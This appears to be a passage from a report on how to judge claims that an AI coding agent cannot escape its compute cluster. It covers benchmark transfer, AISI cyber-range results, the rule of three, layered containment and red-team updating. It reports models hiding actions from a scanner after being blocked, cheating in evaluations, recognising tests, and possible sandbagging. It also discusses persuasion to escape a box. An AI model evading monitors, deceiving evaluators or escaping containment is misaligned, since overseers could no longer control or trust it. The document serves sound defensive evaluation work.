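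Singh and colleagues hold that a benchmark can measure a narrow property comparably across systems, but can't by itself establish that a deployment is safe or how a system behaves outside the benchmark's protocol. They also distinguish reproducibility from transfer. A test may give a model the same score every time and still be a poor guide to what the model would do in a different environment.

Developers can measure how well benchmark results transfer. Singh and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a robotics protocol that runs the same control policies on matching real and simulated tasks and checks whether both rank the policies in the same order. The company could do something similar by running its old checkpoints 9, 10 and 11 both on a benchmark and in its own cluster. If the rankings agreed, the company would have some reason to use the benchmark to compare checkpoints, but it would still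 have no way to convert a benchmark score into the chance of a breach.

### The AI-box role-plays

One of the best-known pieces of evidence about containment is a pair of conversations from 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe in sealed hardware as long as its operators refused to release it. He thought the AI would talk its way out, and offered to demonstrate this by playing the AI in a private chat with a gatekeeper, who had sole power to release it. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he had not been released by the end. The gatekeeper released him in both games.

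After the second game he wrote down a set of rules. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything of real-world value. The gatekeeper has to let the AI out voluntarily, so the AI player cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by simply refusing to be convinced, but has to keep talking until time is up. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

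Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by saying that people who read a transcript would claim they wouldn't have been convinced. He may be right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking what persuaded the gatekeepers. That matters because an argument that would work for a real AI would be worrying, while one that worked only because both players knew it was a game would have little bearing on containment. The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, so readers also have to take Yudkowsky's word that he followed the later rules in those games.

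The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated keeping a superhuman AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine how such an AI could persuade them. His wins are more impressive in one way, because his opponents had committed to refusing. But they had also volunteered for a long argument with him and may have been unusually open to his kind of argument. The computer scientist Hal Finney suggested that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the game, which would at least have shown how firm the commitment was.

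Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying that they seemed curious, not sincerely convinced. He played three of them, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, another player, Tuxedage, reported winning as the AI and proposed changes to the rules. Yudkowsky's 60% success rate, three wins in five games, means very little because he chose his opponents and stopped after he started losing. Nobody can calculate a rate across all players either, because nobody knows how many games ended in a refusal that went unreported.

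Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They count against the claim that nobody could ever be talked into releasing an AI, since a single genuine case would refute it. They have little bearing on checkpoint 12, a coding agent with no gatekeeper to talk to. The company should still add to its list of weaknesses the possibility that the engineer on call could open the perimeter at an agent's request, and check whether this could happen.

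### How evidence expires

Evidence about an AI system can go out of date within weeks. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

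The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten runs each are too few to establish a difference. Randomly splitting all twenty runs, nine of them successful, into two groups of ten would produce a difference of three or more successes about 37% of the time. There is other evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. It completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the April checkpoint had never completed it. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

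The company also could not use similar scores from a few runs to show that checkpoints 11 and 12 are alike. If both had succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the newer one could still have been much more capable.

These tests also measure skill at attacking, which is only one part of a containment claim. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. The network had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm. A model could succeed in every run without leaving AISI's sandbox, and one that failed them all could still get out of the company's cluster through an open port.

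AISI has also estimated how fast this skill is growing. It uses a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

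The difference between the two estimates matters for old evidence. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, the best models will be able to do tasks 1.7 times as long after half a year, and 2.8 times as long after a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, those figures are 2.4 and 5.9. The chance of a breach doesn't rise in proportion to these figures. Being able to do longer tasks makes no difference if the company's cluster has no way out. But if there is a way out that takes an expert three hours to find, the chance may go from almost zero to almost certain within one generation of models.

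The estimates are also rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests had become too easy to measure the best models. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, AISI revised its forecasts upward throughout 2026, but progress was still faster than predicted.

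The clearest case of evidence going out of date came in December 2026, from a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These samples are not much larger than those from The Last Ones, but a change from no successes to all successes is very unlikely to be luck.

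GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in an earlier AISI comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports. Even so, its failures on Zero Energy did not show that the network was secure, because the next model succeeded there. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected the network to remain a challenge for much longer, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

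AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no human defenders were on duty, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

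The setup error is useful generic evidence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network with help from a security company, and that the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The error occurred anyway. It was inside the test network, which AISI had disconnected from the internet, and it did not give the models internet access. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it should make the company less confident in its 0.8% figure for a badly set-up perimeter.

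Capability grows unevenly, so a company that multiplied its old test results by a general rate of progress would get some of them badly wrong. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a commercial evaluator of AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. In one set of challenges, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

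In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). This applies mainly to reassuring evidence, such as an older model's failure to escape a sandbox, which means less with every new model. A successful escape by an older model still counts against the sandbox until somebody closes the escape route.

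### A checklist for transfer

Before the company relies on a result from elsewhere, it should compare the two situations on the version of the boundary and on the model's capability, tools, time budget and incentive to get out. The table makes this comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

| Point of comparison | Zero Energy | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary version | A simulated company network with its own products and settings | The sandbox, virtual machine and perimeter as installed for the run |
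| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against misuse switched off | Checkpoint 12, which may be stronger or weaker |
| Tools | A machine equipped for security testing | A command line, a compiler, a test runner and a read-only package store |
| Time budget | A median of 15.4 hours per run | One session at a time, but 10,000 sessions |
| Incentive to get out | Direct orders to take control of part of the network | Programming tasks, some of which an agent might find easier with outside help |

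The comparison fails on the first point, so the runs provide almost no evidence about whether the company's boundary has a flaw. But they show that the company can't assume a language model is incapable of original work against a hardened network.

Evidence from a mismatched test can still be useful, depending on the direction of the mismatch. Suppose another developer gave a stronger model better tools, more time and direct orders to escape from the same version of the same sandbox, and the model failed. That would be better evidence that the sandbox can contain checkpoint 12 than a failure by a model exactly like it. Likewise, an escape by a weaker model with less time should worry the company more than an escape by a stronger one.

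Evidence is hard to use when some mismatches make the test more demanding than actual use and others make it less demanding. A test might use a stronger model than checkpoint 12 but include only ten runs. If an escape works once in 2,000 tries, ten runs will almost certainly miss it, but 10,000 sessions would produce about five. Incentive is probably the hardest mismatch to assess. An agent told to escape spends all its time trying, while a coding agent may look for a way out only when it gets stuck, and nobody knows in advance how often that will happen.

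### Choosing the comparison class

A starting probability comes from a comparison class, a set of cases similar enough to the current one to be informative about it. Suppose the company finds 20 offline clusters that ran coding agents and that skilled testers searched thoroughly. In 8 of them, the testers found a usable way out, meaning a route by which an agent could exchange data with an outside machine. The company would then start with a probability of 8/20, or 40%, that its own cluster has a usable way out, and revise it after searching that cluster.

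A breach requires an agent to find a way out and take it, so the chance of a breach is lower than the 40% chance that a way out exists. The chance of a badly set-up perimeter takes up 0.8 percentage points of the company's 1% limit, leaving about 0.2 points for less obvious routes. If such a route has a 40% chance of existing, the chance that any agent uses it during the run, given that it exists, has to be below 0.5%. Spread over 10,000 sessions, that is about one in two million per session. The company would need very good evidence about checkpoint 12 to support that figure.

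The 40% depends on which clusters the company counts. The table shows the percentage for other classes, again with invented numbers. The last column is a 95% interval, which accounts only for the uncertainty from the small number of cases.

| Comparison class | Clusters with a way out | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 offline clusters | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Those with the company's make of virtual machine | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
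| Those where the testers used a model as capable as checkpoint 12 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 35% to 88% |
| All agent clusters that testers searched, including ones connected to the internet | 33 of 60 | 55% | 42% to 67% |
| All offline clusters with any public record, most of which nobody searched | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3% to 10% |

Both of the narrower classes are reasonable, but they move the figure in opposite directions. The clusters with the same make of virtual machine suggest that the company's cluster is safer than average, while the clusters examined by stronger testers suggest that weaker testers missed ways out. Ideally the company would use only clusters that match on both counts, but there are just two, and one had a way out. Narrowing the class makes its members more relevant but leaves fewer of them, so the company soon runs out of evidence.

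The class of 200 clusters is the worst guide, although it has the narrowest interval and the most reassuring figure. Most of those clusters have no known way out because nobody looked for one. The interval doesn't account for this, so it makes a bad estimate look precise. A class made up of the AI incidents of 2026 would overstate the risk, because it would include only cases where something had gone wrong.

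One compromise is to count every cluster but give the closest ones more weight. If the company counts each of the five clusters with the company's make of virtual machine as one case, and each of the other fifteen as half a case, the share with a way out is (1 + 3.5) / (5 + 7.5), or 36%, because seven of those fifteen had one. If it gives the extra weight to the nine clusters with strong testers instead, the share is (6 + 1) / (9 + 5.5), or 48%. These two results are 12 percentage points apart, compared with 47 points when the narrow classes were used on their own (20% and 67%). The weight of one half is a judgement, and another reviewer could defend a different one.

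A company that wants approval for its run has a reason to prefer the 20% figure. It should therefore choose the class, and any weights, before it learns which clusters had a way out. If it already knows, it should report the figure for every class it considered, and a reviewer should ask why it left out any class that gives a higher figure.

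## Tests of the system in its own environment

The company can avoid choosing a comparison class by testing checkpoint 12 in the cluster where it will run. Such a test is good at finding ordinary mistakes. But the company claims that breaches will occur in at most about one session in a million, and no test of realistic length can measure a rate that low.

### Preparing the test

Engineers first fix everything that the claim names: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its tools, the instructions that open each session, and the settings of the sandbox, virtual machine and perimeter. They also fix how they will choose the tasks. Singh and colleagues hold that results from a testbed do not extend beyond the hardware, software, workload, timing and environment used in the test. A test made up of easy tasks would therefore give the company little information about sessions in which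 the agent gets stuck.

Somebody who did not build the cluster should then confirm that the boundary is in place. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* observes that testing contracts assume the environment behaves as both parties think it does, and misconfigured test environments made that assumption false several times in 2026. Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to check that the systems are secure before testing and to monitor the models throughout, as Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Three US government agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that go further. The practices advise operators to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, and to bring in independent auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA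 issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

In the running example, an engineer from another team could log in to a session by hand and try to send data to an outside machine. She could also stage fake breaches to test whether the monitors detect them, since the company can count only the breaches that somebody detects.

The company next decides which safeguards to switch off. Developers usually release models with filters that block dangerous behaviour. AISI can disable these filters in its tests to find out what the underlying model can do, and notes that the public does not get models without them. For checkpoint 12, the right setting for each safeguard depends on whether the containment claim relies on it.

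| Safeguard | Setting in the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that stop the model from hacking | Off | The claim should hold even if the model uses all its capabilities |
| Monitor that halts suspicious sessions | Alerts staff but does not halt the session | A halt would hide whether the sandbox and virtual machine would have held |
| Sandbox, virtual machine and perimeter | On, exactly as in the run | The company is testing these |
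| Emergency stop for the whole cluster | On | The test could itself cause a breach |

These settings make the test more dangerous than the run it is meant to check. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents in one of them acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that, before resuming most of its work, AISI tightened the agents' internet access, added monitoring during the tests, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

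### Running it

The company also has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Testers can give the model better instructions, more attempts or more computing time, and how far they should go depends on what they want to learn. A test that copies ordinary work, with no encouragement to escape, estimates how often breaches will happen during the run, while a test that orders the agent to escape and helps it as much as possible is better evidence about whether it can.

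The company needs both tests and should keep their results separate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as the ones they tested. Testers can therefore predict the breach rate in ordinary work from sessions of ordinary work, but not directly from sessions in which agents were ordered to escape.

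The company should also set the number of sessions in advance. If the true breach rate were 1% per session, a batch of 300 sessions would have about a 5% chance of containing no breaches. A company that kept running batches until one had no breaches, and reported only that one, would have a 63% chance of finding one within 20 batches. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of every session, including those that engineers abandoned.

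These results should be kept in tamper-proof storage, with enough detail to reconstruct each session. SC Media suggests following the practice for changes to live software, where engineers record which version ran, which configuration applied, who approved it and what changed. If the company discovers three months later that one server had the wrong settings for two days, it can use this record to find and discard the sessions that ran on that server. Otherwise, the whole test would be in doubt. Somebody also has to read what the agents did, because a tally of results can mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

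The company has to repeat at least part of the test if anything the engineers froze has since changed. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company may need to retest even if the cluster stays the same, because testers may have found a better way to bring out the model's abilities. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies advise operators to check the monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents after an incident.

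### What 300 clean sessions establish

Suppose the company tests checkpoint 12 on ordinary work for 300 sessions and finds no breach. Let *p* be the chance of a breach in one session, and assume that no session affects another. The chance that *n* sessions in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% upper bound on *p*, the company looks for the value at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

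(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *n* = 300, the upper bound is 1% per session. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, which would produce nearly 100 breaches in 10,000 sessions.

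Setting 3/*n* equal to the claim's limit of one in a million gives *n* = 3 million clean sessions. The cluster runs 10,000 sessions in four weeks, so the test would take about 23 years. The stricter limit of one in five million, which allows for a badly set-up perimeter, would require 15 million clean sessions, which would take 115 years.

A shorter run needs less testing, but the rule of three still requires a clean test 300 times as long as the run to support a claim that the chance of a breach during it is below 1%. The company's 300 clean sessions would therefore support that claim for only one further session.

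A breach during the test would be much more informative. If the company's claim were true, only about three in 10,000 tests of this length would include a breach, so a single breach would almost refute the claim.

The same arithmetic applies to the monitors. If they caught all 20 staged breaches, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss would still be 14%. If misses occur at random, allowing for them raises the bound on the breach rate only slightly, from 1% to about 1.2%. But if the monitors can't detect one kind of breach at all, and nobody staged that kind, a test that records no breaches provides no evidence about breaches of that kind.

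The rule of three gives the worst rate that is still plausible after the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failure. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the system, they calculated that after a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance of a further time *t* without failure is

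*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has only a 50% chance of working for another 1,000. Counting sessions instead of hours, 300 clean sessions would give the company a 300/10,300 chance, or about 3%, of getting through its run without a breach. To reach 99%, it would need 990,000 clean sessions. That is about a third of the number from the rule of three, because this method averages over all possible rates instead of using the worst plausible one.

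Littlewood and Strigini also allow for an observer who already has good reason to trust the system. In the simplest version of their formula, earlier evidence counts as *b* additional clean sessions. The company would need *b* + 300 to equal 990,000, so almost all of its confidence would have to come from something other than the test. Testers found a way out of 8 of the 20 similar clusters, and that record doesn't justify nearly so much confidence.

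### Why the sessions are not independent

Both calculations treat each session as a separate trial with the same chance of a breach, but a fault in something the sessions share can affect many of them at once.

This makes a short test very good at finding some faults. Suppose the perimeter has a gap that would show up in one session in 20. The chance that it shows up in none of 300 sessions is 0.95^300, or about one in five million. A clean test would therefore remove most of the 0.8% that the company had allowed for a badly set-up perimeter, but not the part that comes from changes after the test. If that part is a quarter of the total, 0.2 percentage points remain, and the company has learned far more than the rule of three suggests.

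Other kinds of dependence also weaken the test. Suppose the 300 sessions consist of 30 tasks, each repeated ten times. If the agent always does much the same thing on a given task, the company has effectively made only 30 observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Using 300 different tasks would be better, but the agent might still react the same way to every task of a certain kind, such as tasks with no solution.

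The breach rate may also change during the run. If agents can pass information to each other through the package store, a technique that an agent finds in session 2,000 could be available to all later agents. A 300-session test that starts with a fresh store never reaches that stage. Engineers could prevent agents from passing on techniques this way by resetting the store after every session, which would make later sessions more like the tested ones.

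### The limits of reliability testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before it arose for AI agents. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

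The company's claim is less demanding. If a session lasts about an hour, one breach in a million sessions falls within what Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability, which runs from one failure in a thousand hours to one in ten million. A large company might be able to afford three million sessions. It could run them in four weeks by building 300 copies of the cluster and running 10,000 sessions in each. But the claim is about the original cluster. Tests on the copies would be good evidence about checkpoint 12 and about flaws in the virtual machine, which all the copies share, but poor evidence about a port that an engineer left open in the original.

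Testers could also run the test faster. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same requirement. They add that systems with infrequent inputs usually also take longer to handle each one. A coding agent is an example, because it works throughout its sessions, so a test session takes as long as a real one.

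The company also can't easily reach a low failure rate by fixing faults as they appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. The faults that show up most often are fixed first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less. In a set of large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

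A repair can also introduce a new fault. If an agent gets out in session 200 and the engineers close the hole, the cautious choice is to restart the count of clean sessions from zero, because the first 199 tested a different boundary. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. The guidance for airliner software in the early 1990s set no numerical requirement for software errors because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini objected that authorities still required a very low failure probability while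 certifying the software by a method that could not establish it.

### Getting more from a feasible test

One reply is that the company can test each layer of the boundary separately. Suppose an agent has to get through two layers, and 3,000 sessions without a failure for each layer bound that layer's failure rate at one in a thousand. If the layers fail independently, an agent gets through both in at most one session in a million, so the company reaches its target with 6,000 sessions instead of 3 million.

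Layered containment depends on the layers failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini discuss systems that run two versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that one will work when the other fails. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the other fail too. The problem is worse with agents, because an agent that gets out of the sandbox is probably unusually persistent in that session, which makes it more likely to get past the other layers as well.

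An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in 1% of sessions the agent gets stuck and looks for a way out, that each layer has a 10% chance of failing in those sessions, and that neither layer fails in any other session. Each layer still fails in one session in a thousand overall, but both fail in one session in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent. The chance of a breach over the whole run would be 63%.

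*Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-control computers, recommends designing a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. The company could try to follow this advice by removing every physical connection between the cluster and the outside. It would then no longer need to estimate how often its engineers set up firewalls wrongly, and an inspector could check for cables and wireless devices in an afternoon. But staff would have to carry tasks in and finished code out by hand.

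Another reply is to test the system under harder conditions than it will face in the run. Mechanical engineers do this when they load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software in general, because software fails on particular combinations of events and usually has no equivalent of weight for testers to increase. It may work better for containment than for most software, because testers can vary how hard the agent tries to get out.

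Suppose that checkpoint 12 looks for a way out in one ordinary session in 2,000. The company could run a test in which it orders the agent to look for one in every session. If a search is equally likely to succeed in both cases, the breach rate in ordinary sessions is 2,000 times lower than in the test. The company would then need 1,500 test sessions without a breach to bound the test rate at 0.2% and the ordinary rate at one in a million (0.2% divided by 2,000).

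That test is feasible, but its result depends on the figure of 2,000 and on the assumption of equal chances. The company would have to observe tens of thousands of ordinary sessions to estimate that figure well. An agent under orders might also try less hard than one that needs a missing file to finish its task. The calculation leaves out accidental breaches, which need a separate estimate, perhaps from the test on ordinary work.

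The company could also make a weaker claim. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers who needed a lower figure had to add a separate safety mechanism. The company could similarly claim only a modestly low breach rate and ensure that a breach would do little harm, for instance by keeping passwords and confidential data out of the cluster. It would then have to defend a claim about harm, which may be easier than defending a breach rate of one in a million.

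### How a clean test can mislead

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it will in the run, and that the testers have brought out what it can do. If either assumption is false, more test sessions won't correct the error.

Weak elicitation is the most ordinary problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that completing a task proves an AI system has the ability to do it, so successes set a lower bound on what it can do. Failures don't set an upper bound, because the testers may not have given the model enough help. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If the company orders checkpoint 12 to escape but stops each attempt early to save money, the agent may fail only because its budget was too small. The company should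 repeat the test with larger budgets until the agent stops making further progress. If it is still progressing at the largest budget, the test has not found the limit of its ability.

Short tests can also miss failures in agents that work for a long time. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of its long-task model had revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Many of its controls judged one action at a time, but the model could combine steps that each looked acceptable into a sequence that nobody would have approved. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to get at other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then disguised what it was doing, and wrote in its reasoning that it did this to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long sessions.

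The length of a test can decide its result. The same model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, so a test that stopped every session after 45 minutes would have missed it. If the company's sessions can last eight hours, its test sessions should be able to as well. The problem extends beyond coding agents. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026 argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use.

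OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. It then returned the model to a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these failures, and the model did not always attempt the same thing the second time.

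OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use that they can stop. The company might therefore start with 100 closely monitored sessions before allowing the other 9,900. By the rule of three, 100 sessions without a breach would only establish an upper bound of about 3% on the breach rate, so the main benefit of starting gradually is that staff see unexpected behaviour while few agents are running.

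A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. This shows that an agent can learn a good deal about its environment, but not that it behaves differently as a result. If checkpoint 12 behaved better when it recognised a test, the breach rate in the company's 300 sessions would be lower than the rate in real work. The company can reduce this risk by drawing its test sessions at random from its real work queue, so that nothing in the task or the cluster marks them as tests.

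This precaution doesn't help when the company orders the agent to escape, because the order itself reveals the test. The main danger in such a test is that the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging in a purpose-built exercise. The company could also test checkpoint 12 in a copy of the cluster with a planted weakness that a model of its general skill should find. If checkpoint 12 missed the weakness, the company would have reason to distrust its other failures. Even if it found the weakness, the company couldn't be sure that it had tried equally hard elsewhere. The company should therefore have other models and people search the cluster for ways out too, because their results don't depend on how hard checkpoint 12 tries.

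## Red-teaming and the weight of a failed attack

A red team is a group of people or AI agents who try to make a safeguard fail before it fails in real use. In the running example, the company gives its red team an isolated copy of the cluster and asks it to find any way for an agent to exchange data with an outside machine. Unlike the 300 sessions of ordinary work, this is a deliberate attack, and the attackers can be more skilled than checkpoint 12.

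If the team gets out even once, it has refuted the claim that nothing can escape from the version of the cluster it attacked, however many earlier attempts failed. The company's claim that the chance of a breach is below 1% could still be true, because checkpoint 12 might never find the same way out. But the company would then have to show that checkpoint 12 won't find a known route in any of 10,000 sessions. Most companies would fix the flaw instead, which produces a new version of the cluster and so a new claim.

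A red team's failure to find a way out supports the claim only to the extent that the team would have found one if it existed. Beginners given an afternoon would find nothing in a well-built cluster or in most badly built ones, so the company would learn almost nothing from their failure about which kind it has.

### Updating on a search that finds nothing

Similar clusters gave the company a starting probability of 40% that its own cluster has a usable way out. Let *d* be the chance that the red team finds a way out if there is one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that one exists after the team has found nothing:

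0.4(1 − *d*) / (0.4(1 − *d*) + 0.6).

If 40 of 100 clusters like the company's have a way out, a team with a 70% chance of finding it succeeds in 28 of the 40 and misses the other 12. It also finds nothing in the 60 clusters that have no way out, so it reports nothing for 72 clusters, and 12 of those, or 17%, have a way out. A team with a 30% chance misses 28, so 28 of the 88 clusters where it reports nothing, or 32%, have a way out.

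| Chance that the team finds an existing way out | Probability that one exists after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 98.5% | 1% |

A press release saying that experienced professionals attacked the cluster and failed to escape would be compatible with almost any row of this table.

The company doesn't need to reach the last row, because a breach also requires an agent to find the way out and take it. After the clean test on ordinary work, a badly set-up perimeter accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of the 1% limit, which leaves 0.8 points for less obvious routes. When the probability of such a route was 40%, the chance that any agent would use it during the run had to be below 2%. At 17%, that chance can be as high as 4.8%. The actual chance has probably fallen too, since a route that a skilled team missed is likely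 to be difficult. This second benefit depends on the team being at least as capable as checkpoint 12.

Hiring more teams helps less than one might expect, because there may be ways out that no available team would think to look for. If a second team also had a 70% chance of finding any way out that existed, and its misses were independent of the first team's, two failures would bring the probability that there is a way out down to 6%, and four would bring it down to about 0.5%. But if one way out in ten were of a kind that no available team would look for, the probability could never fall below 6%, however many teams the company hired.

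The starting probability of 40% also needs correcting, because it counts only the clusters in which testers found a way out, and those testers presumably missed some. A company that assumes its own testers had a 70% chance of finding a way out shouldn't assume that everybody else's testers were perfect. If the other testers also had a 70% chance, the true share was nearer 57%, and the red team's failure lowers the probability to 29% instead of 17%.

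### Estimating the team's chance of success

The company could ask experts whether *d* is closer to 70% or 30%, but it can also measure *d*. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), which covers ways to predict how many security flaws exist or will come to light, describes a direct method in which a developer plants flaws and counts how many its testers find. Suppose engineers plant 20 flaws in the copy of the cluster, any of which would let an agent out, and the red team finds 14. That gives a rate of 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 86%. If the red team finds nothing else, the probability that the cluster has a way out is 26% at the low end of that interval and 9% at the high end.

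By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that a team has at least a 98.5% chance of finding a flaw, the company would have to plant about 200 realistic flaws and see the team find every one. Engineers can plant only flaws they can think of, and the red team has probably thought of the same ones, so the measured rate is likely to overstate how often the team would find flaws that nobody expected.

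The company can also test its red team on environments already known to be weak. It could rebuild the 8 clusters in which other testers found a way out and count how many its own team can escape. If the team escaped from 6 of the 8, its success rate would be 75%, although with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 41% to 93%. These flaws are more natural than planted ones, but they are all flaws that somebody has already found. If the red team consists of AI agents, the agents may have read about these flaws in training.

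*MobileCybench* (2026) measures how well AI agents find naturally occurring flaws in mobile applications. Its test set contains 24 flaws, one that was already public and 23 that the researchers discovered. Together, the agent configurations tested found 19 of the 24 (79%), with two attempts each. A company that uses only one agent should expect a lower rate. The applications may also contain flaws outside the test set, and nobody can count how many of those the agents missed.

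Each of these rates is the chance of finding a particular flaw. If the cluster has two ways out and a team has an independent 70% chance of finding each, the team has a 91% chance of finding at least one. The update assumed the less favourable case of a single way out.

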